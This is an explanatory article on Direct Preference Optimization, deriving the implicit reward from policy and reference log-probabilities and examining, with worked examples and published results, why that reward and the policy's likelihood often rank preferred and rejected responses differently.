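# Do implicit rewards extracted from a policy describe what the policy does?

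## How a reward is read off a trained language model

Preference training teaches a language model to favour responses that people like. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, a person or another model marks the better one, and training shifts the language model towards the marked responses. The older method uses a second model, called a reward model, to score each response. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that doesn't need a separate reward model. Anyone with both the trained model and the model it started from can still compute a score for a response. This score, the implicit reward, is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained model gives the response and the probability the starting model gives it, multiplied by a constant.

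DPO spread quickly because it takes little compute and is easy to run. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in direct comparisons, but developers of leading models still use DPO because it is simple.

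### The probability of a response

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π is the policy. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

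A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. None of these exceeds 1, so an extra token can never raise the product and nearly always lowers it. A response of ten tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about one in a thousand and a log-probability of −6.9. A twenty-token response that is just as predictable at every step has a probability of about one in a million and a log-probability of −13.9, lower only because the response is longer.

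Length normalization divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives both responses −0.69. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, built a variant of DPO on this average. They argue that it approximates the quantity that guides generation, and point out that beam search, which extends several candidate responses in parallel, commonly ranks candidates this way. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, are more doubtful because nobody has a clear method for sampling from a length-normalized distribution. Their doubt seems right for ordinary sampling, because a model that draws one token at a time produces each response with a frequency given by the product of its token probabilities, regardless of the average. The average is still useful for comparing responses of unequal length, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues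 report both normalized and unnormalized measures.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled "preferred" (y_w, for winner) and the other "rejected" (y_l, for loser). In some datasets people supply the labels, as in Anthropic's collection of 170,000 dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 examples used in many DPO experiments, the scores come from GPT-4. Lambert describes an even less direct method used for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took the preferred responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a very small one, Qwen 3 0.6B. A reward that matches such labels distinguishes a strong model's writing from a weak model's, which is related to human preference but not the same.

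The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects labels to scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scored response has a 73 per cent chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95 per cent chance. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this.

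To build an explicit reward model, developers typically take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train it so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one was preferred. The loss on each pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is small when the preferred response y_w scores well above the rejected response y_l. Then, in reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

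Without a brake, this process can carry the policy into text where the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse its variety into a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore maximize a reward with a penalty attached:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π / π_ref) over responses that the policy generates, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The reference model, π_ref, is normally the model from which preference training starts. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from it.

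### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the same KL-regularized objective and work out which policy would maximize it exactly. Since both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, they combine into one: the average of r − β log(π / π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimizing the average of

log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β))]

The denominator is the reference model's probability, scaled up for responses with high reward. It is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all possible responses need not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum repairs this:

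Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between π and this repaired distribution, minus log Z(x), on which the policy has no influence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, Z(x) is 2.79 and the optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, and the third response's probability rises to 0.80.

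The decisive move is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In the toy case with β = 1, the three log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z(x) = 1.03. Comparing the two models therefore recovers the reward, apart from a shift that is the same for every response to the prompt.

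For a real language model nobody can feasibly compute Z(x) exactly, since the sum runs over every possible response. The Bradley-Terry model makes that unnecessary. It uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, both contain the same β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it. What remains is the DPO loss on a preference pair:

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

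This is the reward-model loss again, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out, with a log-ratio in the place of the separate model's score. That log-ratio, without the Z(x) term, is the implicit reward:

r̂(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It takes one pass of the response through each model to compute. If training has doubled a response's probability and β is 0.1, the implicit reward is about 0.07. If training has halved the probability, it is −0.07. (The missing Z(x) term varies from prompt to prompt, which stands in the way of comparing responses to different prompts.)

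The reward margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses in a pair, and DPO trains the model to widen it. Each update pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down, more strongly for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls further.

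### Four ways to score the result

Researchers have several measures for a model trained like this, and the names are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What counts as a success | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | The preferred response has the higher implicit reward | The preference label |
| Likelihood accuracy | The policy gives the preferred response the higher probability | The preference label |
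| Agreement rate | The implicit reward and the policy's likelihood put two responses in the same order | Each other; no label needed |
| Win rate | A judge prefers the model's own response to a comparison response | The judge's verdict |

Reward accuracy and likelihood accuracy each compare a ranking with the labels. Chen, Malladi and colleagues, like many others, call the second "ranking accuracy". The agreement rate compares the two rankings with each other. The two accuracies do not determine it, so a study that reports similar accuracies has not shown that the rankings match. Suppose both accuracies are 60 per cent on a set of 100 pairs. If the reward and the likelihood rank the same 60 pairs correctly, they agree on all 100. If their errors never fall on the same pair, they agree on only 20.

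Of the four measures, only win rate requires the model to write anything. The other three use existing responses, often from other models. In the original DPO experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries to the human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time. These judgments are noisy. When Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on summaries from the DPO model, GPT-4 agreed with people in 67 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on its instructions, while people agreed with one another in 65 per cent.

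### Quality, change and output

The formula for an implicit reward contains only a constant and the model's probabilities of producing a response before and after training. By definition, the reward describes how training changed that probability. It might also describe how good the response is or what the model will write.

A model with no preference training shows most clearly how implicit rewards can differ from likelihoods. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports the ranking accuracy of both for two such models on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The policy and reference are identical at that point, so every implicit reward is zero and the reward accuracy is 0.500, the level of chance. The models' likelihoods already ranked the responses, but worse than chance, giving the preferred response the higher probability in 43.5 per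 cent of pairs for one model and 43.9 per cent for the other.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) reach the same interpretation using probability theory in *Differential Information*. They treat the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the trained policy as the belief after new information arrives. The ratio of the two, rescaled to sum to 1, is then the distribution that represents the new information alone. If training made safe sentences more probable, for instance, this distribution favors safe sentences, however rare they were to begin with. However, Liu and colleagues also ran DPO with a stronger model as the reference instead of the starting checkpoint. In that case, the log-ratio no longer measures what training changed, because it compares two different models.

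Whether the implicit reward also measures quality is an empirical question. The derivation can't settle it, because every policy is optimal for some reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) defines the reward a policy induces as the reward for which that policy is optimal. Substituting the log-ratio of any two models into the closed-form solution cancels the reference model, makes Z(x) equal 1, and returns the policy unchanged. This would be true even of a model trained on labels assigned by coin toss. Whether the reward measures quality depends on the labels and on how well what the model learned from them generalizes to responses outside the training data.

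Some evidence suggests that it does carry over, with distortions. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a DPO-trained model generate several responses to each prompt, used its own implicit reward to choose the best and the worst, and trained it again on those pairs. The raw reward strongly favoured longer responses, and those it ranked best were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it ranked worst. After they added a length penalty and mixed in some of the original preference data, the retrained models' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, rose by more than 8 points. So the reward contained usable information about quality, along with a length bias that needed correcting.

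Claims about a model's output need separate evidence, because the model samples from π, while the implicit reward is a ratio in which π is only the numerator. Chen, Malladi and colleagues give this as their reason for treating likelihood accuracy as the more important of the two measures in practice. The two rankings can conflict because a response can gain a lot of probability in training and still be improbable. Even the likelihood ranking is incomplete evidence about output, because it covers only the responses someone chose for the pair, and the model may rarely write either of them.

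## Why the reward and the likelihood can rank two responses differently

A little algebra shows when the implicit reward and the policy's likelihood disagree about a pair of responses. Written out for one pair, with the shared prompt left out of the formulas, the reward margin is

margin = β [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] − β [log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)]

Dividing by β and moving the reference term across gives

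log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) = margin / β + [log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)]

The left side is the policy's gap, which is positive when the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. It equals the reward margin divided by β, plus the reference model's gap. The equation only rearranges the definition of the implicit reward, so it holds for any policy, reference model and pair of responses.

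If the margin and the reference gap have the same sign, the two rankings must agree. They conflict when the signs differ and the reference gap is larger in absolute value than the margin divided by β. In that case, training has raised the likelihood of one response relative to the other, but not enough to cancel the initial difference.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the models give a pair these log-probabilities:

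| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −120 | −100 | −20 |
| Policy after training | −112 | −107 | −5 |
| Change | +8 | −7 | +15 |
| Implicit reward | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 |

Consistent with the preference label, training made the preferred response about 3,000 times more probable and the rejected one about 1,100 times less probable, so the implicit reward is 1.5 higher for the preferred response. But the reference model gave the rejected response about 485 million times the probability of the preferred one. Training reduced that ratio by a factor of 3.3 million, so the rejected response is still about 148 times more likely.

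A reference gap of 20 is easy to reach, since two 100-token responses that differ by 0.2 in average log-probability per token are already 20 apart. These gaps grow with length, which may be why Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that the pairs whose order was hardest to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones. The reference model also quite often gives the preferred response the lower probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, computed the gap on UltraFeedback's training pairs for three possible reference models built on Llama 3 8B. Even the one that had already been through preference training with SimPO gave the preferred response the lower probability in about 45 per cent of pairs.

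The likelihood can also rank a pair correctly when the implicit reward ranks it wrongly. If the reference model gives the preferred response a lead of 20 and training shrinks it to 12, the preferred response is still more likely, but the reward margin is −0.8.

### How far the loss has to fall

DPO's loss on a pair depends only on the margin, so a low loss doesn't by itself reveal the likelihood ranking. Chen, Malladi and colleagues worked out what else is needed. Let c be the reference model's lead for the rejected response, log π_ref(y_l) − log π_ref(y_w), which is 20 in the example. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the policy ranks the pair correctly by likelihood if and only if

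loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

The proof is short. By the identity above, the margin is β times the sum of the policy's gap and c, so the loss is −log σ(β(gap + c)). The function −log σ(z) always falls as z rises. The loss is therefore at or below −log σ(βc) exactly when gap + c is at least c, which means that the gap is at least zero. (The theorem counts a tie as correct.)

In the example βc is 2, so the loss must fall below a threshold of 0.127 for the policy to rank the pair correctly. Before training, the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. At a margin of 1.5 the loss is 0.201, which is 71 per cent lower, but the likelihood ranking is still wrong. Another pair with the same loss but a reference lead of 10 would have a threshold of 0.313, and the policy would already rank it correctly.

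The threshold drops quickly as the reference model's error grows. With β at 0.1, it is 0.474 for a lead of 5 and 0.007 for a lead of 50. But Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that if the reference model already ranks the two responses correctly, a loss of 0.6 or less guarantees a correct likelihood ranking. Their argument works for any loss below 0.693.

The training signal also weakens as the margin grows. DPO weights each update to a pair by σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start, 0.18 at the example's margin of 1.5, and 0.12 at the margin of 2 where the likelihood ranking would flip. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction", because the weight shrinks once the policy has improved on the reference model, even if the policy still gives the rejected response the higher likelihood. If the loss used only the policy's gap, with the same β, the weight in the example would be 0.62.

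The fading is premature only if the likelihood ranking should match the label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge one case where it should not. If the label is a mistake and the reference model ranked the two responses better, a stronger push could amplify the error. More generally, whether the ranking should match the label depends on how many people share the preference.

### When the best possible policy keeps the conflict

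So far each pair has had a single label. Suppose instead that many people judge the pair and a proportion α of them choose y_w. Theorem 3.1 of Chen, Malladi and colleagues describes the policy that perfect training on such data would produce:

π\*(y_w) / π\*(y_l) = [π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)] × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data contain the true proportion α, and the policy is flexible enough to reach the optimum. A margin of m then predicts that a proportion σ(m) of people will choose y_w. The average loss over judges is lowest when this prediction matches the true proportion, so at the optimum σ(m) = α, or m = log [α / (1 − α)]. Substituting this margin into the identity and taking exponentials gives the theorem. The same formula holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and an accurate reward model.

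According to the formula, the optimal policy gives y_w the higher probability only if α is greater than σ(βc), so a majority of raters preferring y_w isn't always enough to reverse the reference model's order. In the example, σ(βc) is σ(2), so more than 88 per cent of raters must prefer y_w. At β = 0.01 it is σ(0.2), and about 55 per cent is enough.

Now suppose that 82 per cent of raters prefer y_w. The optimal margin is log(0.82 / 0.18), or about 1.5, which the example's policy already has, so training is complete for this pair. The implicit reward correctly ranks y_w higher, in line with most raters, while the policy still makes y_l 148 times as likely as y_w, as the objective requires. A conflict between the two rankings therefore doesn't by itself show that training failed.

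The fading weight lets training settle at a margin that reflects the proportion of people who hold the preference. If 82 per cent of labels favour y_w and 18 per cent favour y_l, the two groups' pulls cancel at a margin of 1.5, where each majority label pulls the margin up with weight 0.18 and each minority label pulls it down with weight 0.82.

The KL penalty makes the optimal policy keep part of the reference model's order, and Liu and colleagues also identify it as the source of the discrepancy. The penalty holds the policy near the reference model's probabilities unless the difference in reward is large enough to outweigh it. That is sensible when a response is improbable for a good reason, such as being ungrammatical or off-topic, but less so when the reference model is wrong about which of two good answers is better. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.01, an 82 per cent majority requires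 training to shift the log-probability gap by about 150, far more than the reference model's gap of 20, and experiments with smaller β do find better likelihood rankings.

In practice it is hard to tell whether a particular conflict is optimal. Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out that most preference datasets either use one rater per pair or publish only the combined verdict, so α is unknown. With a single vote, the data contain only "y_w preferred", so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Setting α = 1 in the formula gives an infinite probability ratio. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against treating one person's choice as if everyone would make it, because estimating the true proportion takes more samples.

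A conflict on a pair with a single label could come from a sensible compromise between divided raters or from training that stopped early. Both probably occur. Where Chen, Malladi and colleagues had several raters' votes for each pair, they calculated how often the ideal policy would rank pairs correctly. Real models fell well short of that rate, so the objective's optimum can't explain all the conflicts seen in practice.

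For one variant of DPO, a perfect score can even guarantee the wrong likelihood order. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's open-ended loss with a fixed target. Its loss is

( [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] − [log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2τ) )²

where τ is a constant that plays a role similar to β. The loss is zero when training has shifted the gap by exactly 1/(2τ). Chen, Malladi and colleagues show that if the reference model's lead for the rejected response is larger than this, zero loss implies a wrong ranking. With τ = 0.1 the target shift is 5, so a policy with zero loss on the example pair would end with a gap of −15. Only a τ below 0.025 would put the preferred response ahead.

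### Responses of different lengths

The comparisons so far use total log-probabilities. Many studies use the average per token instead, which can change the ranking of the same pair. In the example, the policy's totals are −112 for the preferred response and −107 for the rejected one. If both responses are 100 tokens long, the averages are −1.12 and −1.07, and the ranking still conflicts with the reward. If the preferred response has 140 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the averages are −0.80 and −1.07. The preferred response then ranks first, which removes the conflict, although the model and the total log-probabilities are unchanged. The preferred response needs to be only 5 per cent longer than the rejected one for this to happen.

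In that 140-token case, the reference model's averages are −0.86 and −1.00, so it also gave the preferred response the higher average from the start. The apparent strong prior against the preferred response was a penalty for its length. Preferred responses tend to be longer, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that this can lower a model's unnormalized likelihood accuracy.

Normalization can create conflicts as well as remove them. Dividing each response's log-probability by its length |y| changes the identity to

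log π(y) / |y| = r̂(y) / (β|y|) + log π_ref(y) / |y|

Each reward is now divided by its own response's length, so the difference between two averages no longer depends on the reward margin alone. Suppose a 200-token response has an implicit reward of 1.0 and a 100-token response has 0.8, with β still at 0.1. The longer response's log-probability rose by 10, or 0.05 per token, while the shorter one's rose by 8, or 0.08 per token. If both had the same average log-probability under the reference model, the shorter response has the higher average under the policy, even though the longer one has the higher reward.

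The implicit reward has no explicit correction for length, but it partly corrects for it because both models give long responses low total probabilities, and taking the ratio cancels much of that shared effect. Length still matters because the reward depends on the average change in log-probability per token multiplied by the number of tokens. A uniform gain of 0.05 per token therefore gives a 200-token response twice the reward of a 100-token one.

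Meng and colleagues found a matching pattern in trained models when they measured the rank correlation between a response's length and the average log-probability the model gave it. The correlation was 0.82 for a model trained on total log-probabilities without a reference model, 0.59 for a DPO model, and 0.34 for a model trained on averages. DPO's ratio seems to remove some of the length effect, but less than explicit normalization does. The DPO model's own responses were still about as long as those of the model trained on averages, or slightly shorter, so a higher correlation doesn't translate directly into longer output.

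A length-normalized ranking also doesn't show which response the model produces more often. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the length-normalized likelihood as π(y)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is 0.45 for the 140-token response above and 0.34 for the 100-token one. A third response with a value of 0.40 would bring the sum to 1.19, and there are many more than three plausible responses, so these values can't be probabilities unless a further constant rescales them.

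### When the policy can't represent the true reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. A real language model has a fixed number of parameters, and an update that makes one response more probable also changes the probabilities of others. The model can therefore express only a limited set of implicit rewards. If the reward behind people's preferences lies outside that set, statisticians call the model misspecified.

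Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, DPO finds the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. "Closest" means the smallest KL divergence between predicted and true preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair of responses appears in the data. When no expressible reward fits every comparison, DPO fits the rare comparisons less accurately in order to fit the frequent ones better.

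Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter, θ. The policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, and the reference model, at θ = 0, gives each a third. Changing θ to raise the probability of A or B relative to C lowers the other's by the same factor. The implicit rewards of A and B, measured relative to C, must therefore be equal in size and opposite in sign, whereas the true rewards of both are higher than C's.

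The outcome depends on which comparisons dominate the data. With β = 1, the two extremes work out as follows:

| Response | True reward | Implicit reward, mostly B–C comparisons | Final probability | Implicit reward, mostly A–B comparisons | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.5 | 0.19 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.31 |

When nearly all the comparisons are between B and C, DPO correctly learns that B beats C by 1, but the policy's form then forces A, the best response, down to −1 and into last place. The average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85, so training on accurate preferences makes the policy worse than it was at the start. When nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, A correctly ranks first and the average rises to 2.2, although C now ranks above B. Gopalan and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning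 with an accurate separate reward model would have raised the average reward whichever pairs were common.

In this example, the reference model gives every response the same probability, so by the identity, the reward and the likelihood must rank the responses the same way. That ranking is wrong, but checking the reward against the likelihood would not reveal the problem.

When the reference model gives the responses unequal probabilities, the same limitation can make the implicit reward and the likelihood rank them differently, and the likelihood may be right. Suppose the reference model had made A ten times as probable as B, and the policy could still only multiply the starting probabilities by e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Training mostly on B–C comparisons would again give B an implicit reward 2 higher than A's. That divides A's tenfold lead by e², or about 7.4, leaving A about 1.35 times as probable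 as B. The policy would still make A, the better response, more probable than B, while its implicit reward ranked B above A.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, reach a compatible result by comparing whole training methods. When the policy can represent the optimal solution and reinforcement learning's separate reward model can represent the true reward, DPO and reinforcement learning perform equally well with unlimited data. When only the policy is too limited, reinforcement learning still finds the best policy available, while DPO can fall short. Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't always close that gap. When only the reward model is too limited, DPO does better because it doesn't use one.

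Shi and colleagues also find a difference between DPO and a separate reward model when neither is limited in capacity but data are scarce. In a constructed task, the true reward depends on only k of d features, and a separate reward model can take advantage of this. With n samples, its estimation error is at most of order √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least of order d / n. An implicit reward can thus be inaccurate because the policy had too few examples, even if the policy could have represented the right answer.

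How much misspecification affects large language models is less certain, because a model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than a policy with one parameter. Gopalan and colleagues tested the idea with AuxDPO, a version of DPO that adds an adjustable offset to the reward of each training response. They constrain the offsets so that, near the starting point, the offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express and leave the best policy unchanged. With Llama 3.1 8B trained and tested on separate parts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, DPO improved the likelihood accuracy by 56 per cent relative to the starting model, and AuxDPO improved it by 67 per cent. AuxDPO's larger gain could have other causes, since the offsets also change how much weight training gives each pair. Their tests with most of the model frozen are more telling, because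 a shortage of flexibility should matter most there. AuxDPO performed significantly better than DPO when only the last layer, or a small add-on to it, could change.

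## How often preference-tuned models give preferred responses the higher likelihood

DPO can work as designed and still leave a rejected response more likely than the preferred one. Most of the evidence on how often this happens in real models comes from the same NeurIPS 2024 paper as the theorems above, by Chen, Malladi and colleagues. They published likelihood accuracies for 14 openly available models, then trained nine models of their own to see how the ranking changes during DPO.

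They tested the common belief that preference training makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. As an example of this belief, they quote Rafailov and colleagues, who wrote that DPO "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred" responses. The quoted claim is weaker than the belief, because a relative increase can shrink the rejected response's lead without removing it.

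Chen, Malladi and colleagues measure ranking accuracy because many training methods aim to improve it and because, in their view, DPO directly optimizes it. The second reason is debatable, since DPO's loss depends on the reward margin and its optimum can keep the reference model's ranking of the two responses. They "do not advocate for ranking accuracy as a metric of model quality", and they point out that a model could classify preference pairs perfectly and still write poor text.

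### Scores of released models

Four of the 14 models had already gone through preference training. Zephyr 7B DPO and Tülu 2 DPO 7B came from DPO, and Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT from reinforcement learning. The other ten were pretrained models, such as GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, or models with instruction training only. The researchers drew 1,000 random examples from each dataset, using the test split where one existed, and ranked the responses both by total log-probability (unnormalized) and by the average per token (normalized). The four preference-tuned models scored as follows:

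| Dataset | Source of the labels | Random guessing | Normalized | Unnormalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues), test | Crowdworkers | 50% | 50.9–52.5% | 46.1–46.7% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test | Reddit votes | 50% | 42.5–45.3% | 23.1–24.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation | Four raters per pair | 50% | 53.4–55.6% | 39.1–42.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | Synthetic pairs | 50% | 56.6–95.1% | 75.4–79.6% |
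| StackExchange | User votes | Varies with the number of answers | 32.1–33.0% | 12.8–22.3% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 4.2% | 2.5–3.5% | 1.2–1.8% |

The study's main finding is that most preference-tuned models score below 60 per cent. On HH-RLHF, the normalized scores are within sampling error of chance, which is about three points either way for 1,000 pairs. But a score of 60 per cent means something very different on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. A model gets credit only if it puts all four in the right order, which random guessing does once in 24 tries. A model that swaps two neighbouring responses scores zero on that prompt, even though it orders five of the six pairs correctly. The tuned models still scored below chance, which fits Liu, Liu and Cohan's finding that models without preference training rank UltraFeedback pairs slightly worse than chance.

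The released scores also include the models from which Zephyr and Tülu started their DPO training, and they show that DPO hardly changed how often either model's likelihoods matched the labels. Neither model's score changed by more than 1.4 points on any dataset or split, normalized or not. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr's normalized accuracy went from 54.5 to 54.3 per cent and Tülu's from 53.2 to 53.4. Even on UltraFeedback, which supplied Zephyr's preference pairs, Zephyr's normalized score rose only from 2.7 to 3.5 per cent.

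Synthetic Instruct GPT-J was the only dataset with high scores, and models without preference training also scored high on it. Three of the four tuned models reached 94 to 95 per cent with normalization, but Llama 2 scored 93.6 per cent and GPT-2 scored 81.5 per cent without preference training. The preferred responses in this dataset were evidently easy to recognize as more natural text. The fourth tuned model, Gemma 7B IT, scored only 56.6 per cent, although the pretrained Gemma 7B scored 93.1 per cent.

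### The best accuracy the objective allows

A policy can score low even after perfect training, because the KL penalty can make it keep the reference model's ranking of the two responses. Chen, Malladi and colleagues therefore calculated an "idealized" accuracy, the score of a policy that optimized the objective perfectly. For each pair, they took the reference model's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses and added the shift that perfect training would produce, log[α / (1 − α)] / β, where α is the proportion of raters who chose the preferred response. The idealized accuracy is the share of pairs for which the sum is positive.

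The paper uses AlpacaFarm because the calculation needs several votes per pair. A three-to-one vote gives a log-odds of 1.1. A unanimous vote would give infinity, so the paper sets the losing side's share to 0.001, which gives 6.9. Because β was not known for every model, the paper tries five values from 0.01 to 10 and reports the lowest, median and highest results.

| Model | Normalized: actual | Normalized: idealized (low / median / high) | Unnormalized: actual | Unnormalized: idealized (low / median / high) |
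|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% |

(Gemma's actual scores differ slightly from the 55.6 and 39.1 per cent in the study's full results.)

The alignment gap is the difference between the actual accuracy and the idealized median. It ranges from 19 percentage points for Gemma with normalization to 59 for Llama 2 without it. Gemma's 19 is an outlier, since every other gap is at least 44 points. The gap appears to be the part of the inaccuracy that the KL penalty can't explain.

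The gap also has causes other than failed optimization. The idealized policy is trained on the AlpacaFarm pairs, with the vote shares as labels. The released models were trained on other data, much of it undocumented, so part of the gap may come from preferences that didn't carry over to new prompts. Four votes also give only a rough estimate of what people in general prefer. A response that 80 per cent of people favour wins all four votes 41 per cent of the time, and the calculation then treats its support as 99.9 per cent, which makes the ideal look more attainable than it is.

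The idealized figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, a unanimous vote shifts the total log-probability gap by only 0.69, about as much as one token with probability one half lowers a response's log-probability. Perfect training should then leave nearly every pair in the reference model's order, so the unnormalized accuracy should stay near the 42 per cent that Zephyr's and Tülu's starting models scored, but the lowest published idealized figures for these two models are 90 and 91 per cent. The normalized figures are calculated by adding the same shift to a per-token average, although the formula applies to the total.

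The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a large gap probably remains at the settings DPO users choose. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, gives 0.01 as the β in Zephyr's official recipe. At that value, even a three-to-one vote requires a shift of 110 in total log-probability, or 1.1 per token for a 100-token response. That is enough to reverse most of the reference model's errors by either measure, but Zephyr's scores are far from what that would produce.

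### What happens during training

Released models can't show whether DPO fails to reorder its training pairs or reorders them but fails to generalize to new ones. To find out, Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained their own models and measured how often the models ranked the preferred response higher on the training data. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO, using three random seeds for each model. GPT-2 and Pythia trained for five passes through the data, with a search over β from 0.01 to 10, while Llama 2 trained for one pass with β set to 0.1.

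They followed 1,000 training pairs and recorded whether the reference model and the current policy ranked each one correctly. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the average loss fell and the average reward margin grew steadily, both for pairs that stayed correctly ranked and for pairs that stayed misranked. Only the pairs that training had turned from correctly ranked to misranked got worse. Yet at the lowest validation loss, the policy had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model had misranked.

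A correction rate that low can't raise the overall accuracy much. Before any fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B misranked about 53 per cent of HH-RLHF training pairs by total likelihood. Correcting a tenth of those would add about five percentage points, and pairs that went from right to wrong would offset some of that gain. Likelihood accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the validation loss had long been rising and the model was overfitting.

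The implicit reward can improve without any change in which response is more likely. Every implicit reward starts at zero, so any relative shift in likelihood towards the preferred response gives it the higher reward. But if the reference model favours the dispreferred response, the preferred one becomes more likely only once the shift exceeds the reference model's gap between the two.

Validation loss is lowest when the margins best predict the labels of unseen pairs. That can happen well before the policy has closed the larger gaps on its training pairs, and developers usually stop training then or earlier. In all three model families, the reference model had already ranked correctly most of the pairs that the policy ranked correctly when validation loss was lowest.

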